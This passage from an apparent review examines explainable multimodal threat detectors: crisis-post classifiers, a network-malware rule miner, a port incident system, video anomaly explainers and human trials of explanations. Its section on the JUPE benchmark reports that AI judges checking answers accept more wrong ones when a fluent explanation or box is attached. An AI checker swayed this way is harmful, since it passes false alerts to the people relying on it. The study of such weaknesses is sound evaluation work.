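A depot's software could also calculate the scores without each sensor as soon as the drone probability passes, say, 0.50, so that the guard sees them with the alert if the probability reaches the alert threshold of 0.80. MultiSHAP or a deletion test could run afterwards on the saved recording for the investigator.

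## Threat detectors built to show their own evidence

Researchers have built multimodal systems that display evidence for disaster posts, company networks and port disruptions, though not all are interpretable by design. They tested the systems on recorded or simulated data, and in one case asked students and researchers to look at the evidence. No emergency manager, security analyst or port controller used the evidence to decide how to respond to an alert in any of the published tests.

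### Classifying a disaster post from part of it

VLTCrisis sorts Twitter posts that contain both text and a picture into five classes, such as "infrastructure damage" and "rescue effort". Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026), in *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, describe how it first selects the evidence and then classifies the post:

1. A network called ViLT processes the words together with small square patches of the picture. It turns each word and each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the rest of the post.
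2. A further layer marks each word as evidence or not. It learned this from posts in which three annotators had marked the words that explain the class. In a post about a possible tornado, for example, it keeps "Tree uprooted and whole wall collapsed".
3. Nobody marked the pictures. Instead, the software measures how well each patch matches each selected word, and gives the patch its best score.
4. The software replaces all other words with asterisks and blurs the patches with low scores. A second ViLT network then classifies what is left.

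In symbols, the score *h* of patch *k* is

$$h_k = \max_{j\,\in\,\text{selected words}} \text{match}(\text{patch}_k, \text{word}_j)$$

Unlike a heat map computed afterwards, this design guarantees that a word hidden by an asterisk has no direct effect on the second network. But the blurring is gradual, so a patch with a middling score still partly reaches the second network. The first network also takes the whole post as input and learns to predict its class, so a hidden word can influence which other words it selects. For example, in a post about an earthquake in Iran, the system keeps the numbers of dead and injured but hides the hashtag "#earthquake", and the reader can't tell whether the hashtag affected that choice.

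### What the VLTCrisis tests measured

The researchers used CrisisMMD, a collection of posts about seven natural disasters in 2017. The classes differ greatly in size.

| Class | Texts for training | Posts in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure damage | 496 | 81 |
| Affected individuals | 70 | 9 |
| Rescue effort | 762 | 126 |
| Other relevant information | 1,192 | 235 |
| Not humanitarian | 2,743 | 504 |

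VLTCrisis reached a *macro-F1* of 0.822, the unweighted average of its F-scores for the five classes. The paper's headline gain of "2-35%" is in percentage points, with the smallest gain over IncBERT, a multimodal system that scored 0.804, and the largest over the weakest text-only model, which scored 0.470. The range leaves out FCLIP, a multimodal model without rationales, which scored slightly higher than VLTCrisis at 0.834.

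Because macro-F1 weights the five classes equally, the nine posts about affected individuals determine a fifth of the score. If a system finds six of the nine without any false alarms, its F-score for the class is 0.80. Finding one more raises that to 0.875 and adds 1.5 points to macro-F1, more than the gap between VLTCrisis and FCLIP. In the per-disaster results, VLTCrisis scored zero on this class for all three hurricanes in the data. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples, but an emergency manager would want to know about these scores before relying on the system to find people who are hurt or missing.

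It is also unclear how much accuracy the design loses. According to an appendix, the score is 0.822 when the second network receives the original text and picture. Elsewhere the paper reports that performance falls by 0.072 when the network receives only the selected evidence. If that drop is measured from 0.822, the version that classifies from inspectable evidence scores about 0.75, which is below IncBERT. But the description of the method implies that the final classification always uses the selected evidence. In that case 0.822 would already be the score for the evidence-based version, and the drop of 0.072 would be hard to explain.

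When the researchers removed the selected evidence and kept the rest, performance fell by 51.4 points. In the same test, it fell by 17.4 points for an image-only model with a post hoc heat map and by 47.5 points for an earlier text-only system with rationales. Some of the large drop is to be expected, because the annotators had chosen words that gave away the class, and the second network had trained on the chosen words, not on leftovers such as "Pics from Iran". The test confirms that the selected parts contain most of the useful information. But like the deletion tests in the previous section, it can't distinguish the effect of losing evidence from the network's reaction to unfamiliar input.

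Twenty graduate students and research scholars then tried to name the class from the evidence alone. They were right in 60% to 64% of cases with only the words, 57% to 66% with only the picture, and 65% to 70% with both. They had seen half the evidence for each post before they saw both halves together, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Nobody judged the complete posts, so it is unknown how much a reader loses by seeing only the evidence.

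In a separate comparison of picture evidence, participants named the class correctly in 74% of cases with the patches from VLTCrisis and 62% with the heat map from the image-only model. When shown both along with the correct class, they found the VLTCrisis patches more helpful 81% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models interpretable by design help more than post hoc explanations. However, the two models also differ in their input, since VLTCrisis used the text as well as the picture. The comparison used only 20 pictures, all of which both models had classified correctly. Operators most need explanations to recognise wrong alerts, but the study did not include any wrong alerts.

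The researchers tested whether VLTCrisis would work on posts from another collection by running it on 60 of them without further training. Ten people judged each half of the posts. They accepted the predicted class in 85% of cases in one half and 72% in the other, which the paper rounds to an accuracy of 80%. But the judges saw the prediction before they answered, so the figure measures how often they agreed with a suggested answer. The judges also found that the picture evidence fitted the text evidence in 83% of cases, which is unsurprising because the system selects image patches that fit the text.

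### A picture selected to fit the words

Because the patch formula matches parts of the image to words in the text, its highlights can make a false report look supported. Suppose a post claims that a bridge has just collapsed in a town, and attaches a genuine photograph of a bridge that collapsed somewhere else three years ago. VLTCrisis selects the words "bridge" and "collapsed", looks for patches that match them, and highlights the broken span. An emergency manager sees text and picture supporting each other, but the software looked for the broken span because the text mentioned it, so the highlight isn't independent evidence that the report is true.

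The odds formula from the first section illustrates how little the picture adds. Suppose 90% of true damage reports and 80% of false ones come with a picture of damage, because people who invent a report can easily find one. The picture then multiplies the odds that the report is true by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so a report with a 50% chance of being true rises to 53%. Highlighting the damage in red does not change that probability, but may well make the report more convincing.

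The method can also hide evidence. If the text mentions a flooded car and the photograph shows a person on a roof behind it, the person may match none of the selected words, in which case the software will blur the most urgent part of the picture.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes agreement between text and picture. To check this assumption, they asked two AI models to rate how well each text matched its picture, from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.1 and 3.8, and the two ratings differed by at most one point in 98% of cases. With averages near 4, a minority of posts could still have clear mismatches. More seriously, the photograph of the wrong bridge would get a high rating, since it does show a collapsed bridge.

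The researchers also used only posts whose text and picture had the same label, which removed many disagreements from the data before the test. *CrisisKAN* (Gupta, Saini and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much such a filter removes. It used CrisisMMD for a similar task, with slightly different classes, and its training set had 8,348 pairs of text and picture without the filter and 2,874 with it. So about two thirds of the pairs had different labels. Not all of these are contradictions, since a text about donations can reasonably accompany a photograph of a ruined house, but a live system clearly can't assume that text and picture will agree.

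CrisisKAN makes the modalities depend on each other in another way, by calculating weights for the picture's features entirely from the text and weights for the text's features entirely from the picture. It also adds Wikipedia passages about places and events named in the post. When Gupta and colleagues also trained on pairs whose text and picture had different labels, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.1%. Both tests used only posts with matching labels, so neither CrisisKAN nor VLTCrisis has a published result for posts in which text and picture disagree.

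CrisisKAN, which its paper presents as explainable, explains its decisions only with a post hoc Grad-CAM heat map of the picture. The map doesn't show which words or Wikipedia passages influenced a decision, so an operator couldn't tell from it if an article about Hurricane Harvey had been decisive. The researchers compared a few heat maps with those of an older model and judged by eye that theirs covered more relevant regions. They report no deletion test and no ratings by other people.

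A manager who wants independent evidence would be better served by a detector that classifies the picture and the text separately and shows both results. Nguyen and colleagues ran almost this test to measure accuracy, and got a macro-F1 of 0.691 from pictures and 0.643 from text. The separate results would be less accurate than the combined one, but the manager could see when they disagreed. They would not expose the old photograph of the bridge, because that requires checking where and when it was taken.

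### Rules that join events on a computer

A rule can directly state a relation between modalities, which a heat map can't. *A framework for comprehensible multi-modal detection of cyber threats* (Kohout, Škarda and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule-based detector that engineers at Cisco built for company networks. It combines network logs with records of events such as downloads and newly started programs, collected by software on each computer.

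About 300 small detectors each monitor one modality and report events, such as "unusual file type" or "contact with a rarely visited site". Another component works out which computer had each network address at the time, so that it can list all of a computer's events together. It discards addresses that several computers used at once. The engineers grouped computers by known infection and searched each group for events that often occurred together. They discarded combinations that were also common in other groups and kept the rest as rules. When a computer matches rules for several threats, the system chooses the threat with the most matching rules, or the more severe threat if there is a tie.

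An analyst who receives such an alert can see the rules that produced it, so the explanation is faithful at the level of the rules. It is less complete at the level of the detectors, because some of the 300 are trained classifiers, and "unusual file" doesn't explain what made the file unusual.

Their main example is Shlayer, a program that infects Apple computers by posing as an update for the Flash player. The mined rule contains five network events and four events on the computer, including a first visit to a site through a very long address, a compressed file of an unusual type, and repeated contact with a rarely visited site. Neither kind of event revealed the infection on its own. The engineers also explain how the events fit together, from the fake update to the theft of data, but they draw on their knowledge of Shlayer to do so. The rule lists events that occur together but not their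 order, so an analyst who wants the timeline that Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees asked for would have to build it from the timestamps.

The engineers tested the system on 30 days of data from about 758,000 computers and other devices in 33 corporate networks. For 8 of the 13 types of malware in their results, combining the modalities gave the same precision and recall as the better modality by itself. For three it made a small difference, not always for the better. The gain came from two types that neither modality could detect alone:

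| Type of malware | Share of alerts that were right | Share of infected devices found |
|---|---|---|
| Shlayer | 14% | 5% |
| Trojan | 83% | 20% |

The paper's best story comes from an alert that was right only about 14% of the time. Kohout and colleagues say that the absolute values are not their main interest, which is reasonable for a first demonstration that events from separate systems can be joined. For an analyst, though, that rate matters at least as much as the nine events. Kohout and colleagues argue that response teams may overlook a detection that comes without a proper story, but they didn't test whether analysts understood these stories or dismissed the false ones.

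### Evidence trails at a port

ARGUS attaches a confidence value and a list of sources to every incident it reports. Janzen, Kumari and Maass presented it as work in progress in June 2026, in *Multimodal Situational Awareness for Civil-Military Coordination in Port Disruption Scenarios*. They designed it for ports that serve both civilian and military traffic, and built a prototype for Wilhelmshaven in Germany. It takes in emergency radio messages, social media posts, news headlines and water levels, and merges reports of compatible types that are within 60 minutes and 3 kilometres of each other. The confidence value rises with the reliability of the sources, the number of reports and the agreement between modalities, and falls when reports contradict each other.

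All the data came from a simulation of 100 incidents, which produced 198 reports. ARGUS merged these into 84 incidents, so an operator would have fewer than half as many items to read. But in 51 cases it merged separate incidents into one. The simulated incidents averaged about one every half hour, so a 60-minute merging window made such errors likely.

These errors make the explanation wrong as well as the count. If a radio message reports a flooded underpass, and 40 minutes later a post reports a different flooded road 2.5 kilometres away, ARGUS could combine the two reports into one incident with two sources. The operator would see confirmation across modalities and a higher confidence value, although each flood has only one source.

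The confidence values were only a rough guide to whether an incident was correct. They averaged 0.66 for correct incidents and 0.65 for incorrect ones, though the medians were further apart, at 0.78 and 0.50. The next table converts the paper's percentages to counts.

| Confidence | Incidents | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 37 | 20 | 9 | 8 |
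| 0.7 to 1.0 | 42 | 31 | 4 | 7 |

The researchers describe the association between confidence and correctness as positive though imperfect. It holds between the upper two rows of confidence, but all five incidents with the lowest values were correct. Five incidents are too few to conclude much, but an operator who dismissed everything below 0.3 in this simulation would have dismissed only real incidents.

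ARGUS found contradictory reports in five incidents and gave all five incidents a value below 0.60. This handles conflict better than the Dempster–Shafer rule, whose uncertainty figure fell when two sensors strongly disagreed. However, the simulation didn't record which incidents contained real contradictions, so the result confirms only that the penalty for contradictions works as programmed.

The evidence trail stores snippets of text without structured identifiers for their sources, and the suggested responses, such as rerouting a convoy, don't show which rule produced them. Janzen and colleagues list both as problems to solve and plan tests with operators and real data.

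### Written explanations of video alerts

Newer detectors often produce written explanations. A multimodal language model takes video frames and a written question, then generates its answer a word or part of a word at a time, based on the frames, the question and the text so far. If it writes "abnormal" first, it then generates a reason that fits that word. If it writes the reasoning first, the verdict can depend on that text, but also on something in the frames that the text doesn't mention. In both cases, the model has learned to write text that resembles a good explanation, but nothing in this process ensures that the text reports what determined the verdict.

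At the depot, such a model might write that a small dark object is moving steadily above the trees and that the sound is consistent with electric motors. The guard can look for the object in the picture but can't check whether the sound affected the model's verdict.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) write in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* that detectors of unusual events in video typically produce the anomaly score in one branch of the network, without using the description produced in another. They name VERA as an exception, because it calculates the score using the questions it has learned to ask about a video. To illustrate the problem, they told a model called Holmes-VAU to ignore one of the people in a video of a robbery. Its explanation changed but the score stayed nearly identical, and the new explanation mentioned the person it was supposed to ignore.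 One video doesn't establish how often this happens.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev propose changing a detector's input to test what its score depends on. An AI model first lists the people or objects in each video, their actions and the outcomes, such as a person who takes cash and a shop that loses it. A second model learns to reconstruct the detector's input from such a list. The researchers then remove part of the list, reconstruct the input again and compare the detector's two scores. In all six detectors they tested, removing the chains of events that led to an outcome changed the score far more than removing the same number of random items, which is some evidence that the detectors respond to events.

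Their test can't show whether a detector also relies on the background, because they trained the second model so that removing background items makes almost no difference. That matters because they cite earlier work by Liu and Ma in which detectors used the scene as a shortcut for the event. The test can also find only what the first AI model listed. It covers only video, but the same approach could show whether a written explanation at the depot names the evidence that changed the score.

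Producing the verdict and the explanation in a single process makes them more consistent with each other, but doesn't guarantee that either reflects what the model has detected. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, compared a language model's stated choice between "normal" and "abnormal" with the information in its internal features. On a collection of violent and ordinary videos, the stated choice had an average precision of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. The best simple formula applied to the same features reached 0.96. That formula used frame-by-frame labels that a working system wouldn't have, so such a system couldn't be expected to reach 0.96. But the gap shows that the features held much more evidence about violence than the model's answer used, and an explanation that agrees with the answer may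 leave out the same evidence.

A small amount of extra training raised the score of the stated choice to 0.83. When Huang and colleagues also trained the same few parameters to write explanations, the score fell back to 0.73. They think the two goals competed for the limited capacity of those parameters, and they left explanation training out of the final method. Training more parameters might accommodate both. Buyers should therefore ask for the detector's accuracy with explanation training included, because a vendor may have measured it without.

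Researchers usually evaluate written explanations by asking whether they fit the picture. In *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), six volunteers rated 50 explanations of anomalies in plotted sensor data without knowing which of two models had written each one. They judged whether each claim was visible in the plot and whether the text avoided unsupported claims, and the specially trained model did better. Unlike operators, the volunteers could see the correct location of each anomaly, so their ratings measure plausibility against a known answer rather than faithfulness.

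*Instance-Aligned Captions for Explainable Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) criticises text-only explanations because they often don't identify who caused the event or where in the picture it happened. "A man attacks another man" is little help when nine people are on screen. The paper proposes captions tied to each person or object. These would make an explanation quicker to check, but that helps only if people do check it and don't take the marked person or object as proof.

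### When a plausible explanation misleads the checker

A company could have a second AI model check alerts before they reach a guard, and researchers already use such *AI judges* to grade answers and explanations. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such judges work, using a benchmark called JUPE. Each of 14 judges received a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The main set had 96 wrong and 84 correct answers about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause mistakes. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with each answer.

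| Average of 14 judges | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Judges became more willing to accept everything. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell right from wrong. If *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, the two quantities are

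$$\text{ability} = z(\text{wrong rejected}) - z(\text{correct rejected})$$

$$\text{strictness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{wrong rejected}) + z(\text{correct rejected})]$$

Calculated from the averages in the table, ability rises only from 0.54 to 0.61 with a plain justification, while strictness falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and found the same pattern. The average fall in strictness was statistically clear, but the small change in ability could be due to chance. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

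That small change in accuracy would be misleading at the depot. Suppose 1,000 alerts reach an AI judge, 17 of them are real, and the rates from JUPE apply. Without explanations, the judge passes on 566 false alerts and 13 real ones. With a plain justification attached to each alert, it passes on 691 false alerts and 15 real ones. Without anyone having chosen this tradeoff, the guards get 125 more false alerts and about two more alerts for real drones.

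The content of the explanation affected how strict the judges were. Generic text about "key visual elements" made them slightly stricter, and reasoning borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than an ordinary justification, so a fluent explanation can have this effect even when the vendor doesn't intend to deceive.

In a further test with 12 AI judges, the researchers drew a red box around the object named in the proposed answer. The judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 57.5% when they saw a plain explanation, and 50.3% when they also saw the box. The box correctly marked the named object, but the answer was wrong. A display that ties words to regions of a picture can therefore make a false alert more convincing to an AI judge, even if it makes the alert easier to check.

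These numbers call for some caution. The researchers set each judge's reasoning to the lowest level its provider offered, and the questions were hard enough that the judges averaged only 52% when they answered them directly. On easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments still lowered rejection of wrong answers, but only from 84% to 77%. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without in the main set, although Luna was misled in the test with boxes. Guards may also be more or less easily swayed than AI judges.

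JUPE casts doubt on evaluations in which one AI model judges another's explanations. The two models that rated agreement between text and image for VLTCrisis had a different task, but they also had to compare fluent text with an image, and nobody checked their ratings against human ratings.

Across ten judges, telling them to be conservative raised rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to explanations alone, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. But the instruction to be conservative raised rejection by 22.7 percentage points for one model and lowered it by 1.0 for another, so Cai and colleagues recommend testing each model separately. A simpler precaution is to make the judge record its verdict before it sees any explanation. This corresponds to the condition without explanations in JUPE's main set, where the judges caught the most wrong answers on average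 but also rejected nearly twice as many correct ones.

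## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge a prediction

Two experiments compared people's judgements with and without explanations. The participants were members of the public and the models processed single images, so the results apply only partly to a guard using a detector that combines several kinds of input.

### Screening bags with an AI's help

In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 280 adults in the United States acted as airport baggage screeners. They didn't need experience of the job. Each judged X-ray images of 39 bags with an AI that reported either a prohibited object, such as a gun, a knife or a wrench, or nothing. Participants said whether they agreed with the AI. They could then open the bag, which revealed any prohibited objects with certainty but delayed the next bag by 10 seconds. They had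 30 minutes and earned 15 cents for each correct bag on top of a fixed $8.

The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next 3 and right about the last 24. The researchers chose easy bags for the three errors so that participants could notice them. They varied three things:

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Explanation | None; a heat map of the area the AI had used; or two similar objects from its training data |
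| The three errors | All false alarms, or all misses |
| Delivery | With every bag; only with difficult bags; or on request |

This gave 14 groups of about 20 people, because those without explanations needed only one form of delivery.

Explanations made no clear difference to accuracy. Among the 121 participants who always or never saw an explanation, accuracy did not differ significantly between displays. But the task left little room for improvement, since people in a pilot study got 91.3% of the bags right without any AI. And if an explanation misled someone on one of the three errors, their accuracy over 39 bags would fall by less than 3 percentage points.

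Participants who saw the similar objects with every bag agreed with the AI more often than those who saw heat maps or no explanation, and those two groups agreed with it about equally often. The AI was right about 36 of the 39 bags, so agreeing more often is a problem only if people also agreed more with its three errors.

Wang and colleagues compared heat maps with similar objects among the 232 participants who had seen explanations both before and after the errors. The odds of agreeing with the AI when it was wrong were 0.30 times as high with heat maps as with similar objects (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.56). For example, if 20% of the people shown similar objects agreed with a wrong result, about 7% of those shown heat maps would. Participants shown similar objects also made less accurate decisions during the errors.

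The study's most useful result for a designer is that heat maps did better than similar objects when the AI was wrong. This doesn't establish that heat maps did better than no explanation. In the analysis that included people who saw no explanation, the effect of the display on agreement did not differ significantly between the bags the AI got wrong and the other bags.

When the AI reported nothing, the researchers showed participants only a sentence, without a heat map or similar objects. One group read that the AI had found no attributes of a prohibited object, and the other read that nothing looked similar to the prohibited objects it had learned. About half of the participants therefore had no picture to guide or mislead them when the AI missed an object, but the published comparison pools them with those who saw false alarms. The gap may come entirely from the false alarms, or partly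 from the wording or from habits that people formed on earlier bags.

The researchers also excluded one of the original 281 participants for agreeing with all three errors, which they took as a sign of poor understanding or attention. This rule is awkward in a study of over-reliance, although excluding one person can hardly have changed the results.

### Trust ratings that moved without the decisions

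When the AI made a false alarm, the odds that participants opened the bag were 3.4 times as high as when it missed an object. Only the false alarms came with pictures, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these concrete explanations made people more careful. But people have reason to open a bag when the AI reports a knife, with or without a heat map. This analysis left out the participants who received false alarms without any explanation. Comparing them with the others during the errors would have helped to separate the two causes. Over all 39 bags, people with and without explanations opened about the same share.

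People who saw explanations on request rated the AI as more dependable, and reported more confidence and trust in it, than people who saw explanations with every bag. The method of delivery had no significant effect on agreement or accuracy, so the higher trust ratings are not evidence that putting explanations behind a button improves decisions.

Even the ratings are less certain than they seem. The researchers tested each of 12 statements about trust separately, so a few differences could be due to chance. They also excluded eight people in the on-request groups who had not looked at explanations both before and after the errors. Those eight may have had the least use for explanations, and the researchers excluded no one on this basis from the groups that saw an explanation with every bag.

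People who had experienced three misses rated the AI as less harmful and as having more integrity than people who had experienced three false alarms did, even though a missed gun at an airport is far worse than an unnecessary search. Trust ratings can evidently reflect how an error feels to the person at the screen more than the damage it could do.

The experiment differed from airport screening in other ways. Roughly two thirds of the bags contained a prohibited object, whereas real screeners rarely see one, and real errors are often harder to spot than the three in the study. Wang and colleagues have started a field study with US Transportation Security Administration officers, which should show whether professionals respond the same way. Other baggage experiments have varied the alarm's reliability or format instead of an explanation.

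### Guessing a classifier's mistake

*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) found that explanations made people measurably worse at guessing an image classifier's wrong labels. In the experiment, 150 online workers saw photographs that the classifier had labelled wrongly. They were told the correct label and that the classifier had chosen a different one. They then had to pick the classifier's label from five options, four of which the researchers had drawn at random from about 1,000 possible labels. Some workers also saw five heat maps of the photograph, including one from Grad-CAM and three that showed only the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the picture.

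The researchers reasoned that if heat maps explain how a classifier works, people who see them should be better at predicting its output. In the first experiment, workers who saw heat maps picked the right label 73% of the time, compared with 81% for those who didn't. But the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. A second experiment used the same 200 new photographs in both conditions and assigned each worker to only one. Accuracy was 63% with heat maps and 73% without, so the difference did not come only from easier photographs in one condition.

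Shen and Huang had also sorted the photographs by the apparent cause of the classifier's mistake. These are the results of the second experiment:

| Apparent cause of the mistake | Photographs | With heat maps | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| Labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| Confused two things that look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
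| Relied on the background | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The official label may be wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

The photographs of things that look alike account for about 95% of the overall difference, because there are many of them and the gap is large. The differences in the other four rows nearly cancel out. A person also hardly needs to understand the classifier to judge the look-alike photographs, because with four random options, the right answer is often the only one that resembles the object in the photograph. A page of partly blacked-out pictures may have distracted workers from this simple comparison, which already worked well.

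That explanation is a guess that the experiment can't confirm. Shen and Huang suggest other possible explanations, including that heat maps are a poor format and that the methods behind them work badly when the classifier fails. The workers also saw all five maps on one page, so it is unclear whether one good map would have helped.

By contrast, workers with heat maps did slightly better in both experiments in the first two rows. If a classifier has labelled the wrong object, a map of the image areas it relied on nearly reveals the answer. The differences were too small to be statistically significant, but they fit the limited use that earlier tests suggested for heat maps, showing people where to look.

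### Predicting the model, spotting its errors and deciding what to do

A guard at the depot could face three tasks that experiments on explanations often treat as one:

- Predicting the model means knowing what the detector would report, for example if a gull flew past or the microphone failed.
- Spotting an error means recognising that the alert on the screen is false.
- Deciding means choosing whether to dismiss the alert, turn another camera towards the trees or stop the tanker loading.

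Predicting a detector's output, judging whether an alert is correct, understanding an error and deciding what to do are different skills, and a person can have one without another. A guard who has learned that the detector reports a drone whenever the electrical transformer hums can predict its output well and dismiss some alerts. But a guard could predict every output and still not know whether a drone is there tonight. Another guard might see at once that the reported drone is a bird without knowing why the detector went wrong. And a guard who thinks an alert is probably false may still be right to stop the loading, if missing a drone would be much worse than an hour's delay.

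Shen and Huang tested only whether people could guess the model's prediction. Their workers already knew the correct label and that the classifier was wrong, so the drop from 73% to 63% doesn't show that heat maps make errors harder to notice. A guard also doesn't need to guess the prediction, because a live alert displays it. The baggage experiment is closer to triage, because participants had to notice the AI's errors themselves and then decide whether to spend 10 seconds checking.

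Neither experiment shows whether people can use an explanation that divides a score between sensors. *From transparency to trust*, a doctoral project, describes plans to develop such an explanation for a military detector that combines infrared and ordinary colour images. Its planned experiment, which is much closer to the guard's problem on a windy night, would test whether explanations lead to well-founded trust or over-reliance when the detector's reliability changes.

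### The average effect across experiments

Single experiments can disagree by chance, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 reports. In every study, participants chose between categories, and separate groups worked with and without explanations. The analysis excluded studies in which participants predicted the model's output, so it does not cover Shen and Huang's task.

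Haag measured effects in standard deviations, which express a difference between groups relative to how much individual scores vary.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The lower row isolates the effect of the explanation. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, an effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen person with only the AI's prediction about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the average gain is about one point. A vendor who reports that people did much better with an explained alert than with no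 detector is making the comparison in the upper row, and most of that gain probably comes from the prediction.

Even the small effect is uncertain. It was 0.28 in comparisons from the four studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those from studies with a low risk, which was not statistically significant. Without the four high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and its confidence interval included zero. Schemmer and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of nine articles also found a small, non-significant effect.

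The type of explanation did not account for the variation. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that highlight parts of the input, 0.07 for examples, and −0.02 for explanations of what would have to change for a different prediction. These differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that the effect depends on whether an explanation suits the mental work the task requires. Wang and colleagues propose much the same reason why showing people similar examples did badly with baggage but had helped them recognise mushrooms in earlier studies. To find a knife in a cluttered bag, people need to know where to look, which a heat map shows, whereas to identify a mushroom they need to compare the whole object with others. The idea is plausible, but both papers use it to interpret existing results. Testing it would require predicting which display will work for which task before running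 the experiment.

Haag did not compare professionals with lay people, so the average can't show whether analysts or screeners would gain more than lay people. It also covers only accuracy, not the time people spent reading.

### Why more agreement can look like better judgement

An average gain in accuracy could come from the pattern seen in the AI judges in the previous section, which accepted more right and wrong answers alike. Suppose an explanation raises people's agreement by the same amount whether the system is right or wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, the effect on accuracy is

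$$\text{change in accuracy} = d \times (2p - 1)$$

Here *d* is the rise in agreement and *p* is the share of the system's outputs that are right. Because agreeing with a wrong output hurts, more agreement helps overall only if the system is right more often than it is wrong.

| System's outputs that are right | Effect of a 10-point rise in agreement |
|---|---|
| 92%, as in the baggage experiment | +8.5 points |
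| 46%, the depot's alerts with independent sensors | −0.8 points |
| 1.7%, the depot's alerts with many shared false alarms | −9.7 points |

In an experiment with an accurate model, an explanation that only persuades people to accept the model's output could therefore seem to help. The same explanation would lower the guard's accuracy at the depot, where the guard sees only the alerts and most of them are false. A buyer who hears that explanations improved accuracy in a trial should ask how often the model was right, and how accurate people were when it was right and when it was wrong.

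### How an explanation might cause over-reliance

The usual account is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, so they check it less. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that seeing two knives from the training data as similar objects may have given participants a "false sense of confidence" that an AI trained on such objects must be right about this one.

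They didn't test that idea, and some of their results fit it poorly. Participants who saw an explanation with every bag did not rate the AI as more trustworthy on any of the 12 statements than participants who saw none. Those ratings should have been higher if explanations work mainly as a sign of competence. Participants who could choose when to see explanations also trusted the AI more than those who saw one with every bag, so more explanations didn't simply bring more trust.

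A simpler cause may be the choice of similar objects. The software always picked them from the class that the AI had predicted. When the AI mistook a harmless object for a knife, the software displayed two real knives, and never a comb or a pen that might have looked just as similar. Wang and colleagues note that the earlier studies in which similar examples helped had included some from several classes.

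The two accounts suggest different remedies. If any explanation makes the system seem competent, designers should show fewer explanations or add warnings. If the problem is one-sided evidence, they should also show evidence for the alternative. At the depot, the second remedy could mean showing two recordings of drones next to the two most similar recordings of birds. The guard would need longer to look at four clips than at two, but might notice that tonight's speck moves more like the birds. An experiment could separate the causes by giving some people an explanation that contains no information about the case. If that also raised agreement with wrong outputs, the presence of an explanation would be enough to cause the effect. Such generic text made the AI judges slightly stricter, but people may react differently.

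People can also over-rely on a system by becoming passive. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2025) gave navigators labels, diagrams and simulations of what a collision-avoidance system was doing. Their awareness of the situation did not improve uniformly, and they tended towards passive decision-making. Any display that shows a system's plan clearly may therefore lead navigators to follow the plan instead of watching the sea.

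### Making people decide first

One proposed remedy is to make operators record their own judgement before they see the system's prediction and explanation. The main argument for this, as for using independent sensors, is that an operator's judgement adds evidence only if it doesn't simply repeat the detector's.

Suppose 46% of the depot's alerts are real. A guard who watches the raw video and listens to the sound, without seeing the score or the red box, says "drone" for 80% of the real alerts and 20% of the false ones. That answer multiplies the odds that an alert is real by 4, raising the probability from 46% to 77%. Now suppose the guard sees the red box first and says "drone" for 98% of the real alerts and 90% of the false ones. The answer then raises the probability only to 48%, so a supervisor who hears that the guard agrees would learn almost nothing. These rates are invented, but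 a depot could measure its own by mixing recordings with known outcomes into the guards' work.

Having people decide before they see the explanation also leaves a record of how often it changed their minds, and whether for better or worse. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* used this order in its survey of seafarers. Their agreement that the assistant had changed their plans was slightly higher in dense traffic. But the assistant was always right, so the survey couldn't show whether deciding first protects people from a wrong recommendation. Deciding first could also make people cling to a bad first impression when the system is right.

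Recording a first judgement also takes time. If it takes 10 seconds per alert, a security centre with 3,832 alerts a day would need almost 11 extra hours of work a day. A depot with three alerts a night would need only half a minute, but if the drone reaches the fence in 40 seconds, 10 seconds is a quarter of the time available. Centres could require a first judgement only for alerts that might lead to a disruptive step, such as shutting down a server, or for a random sample of alerts.

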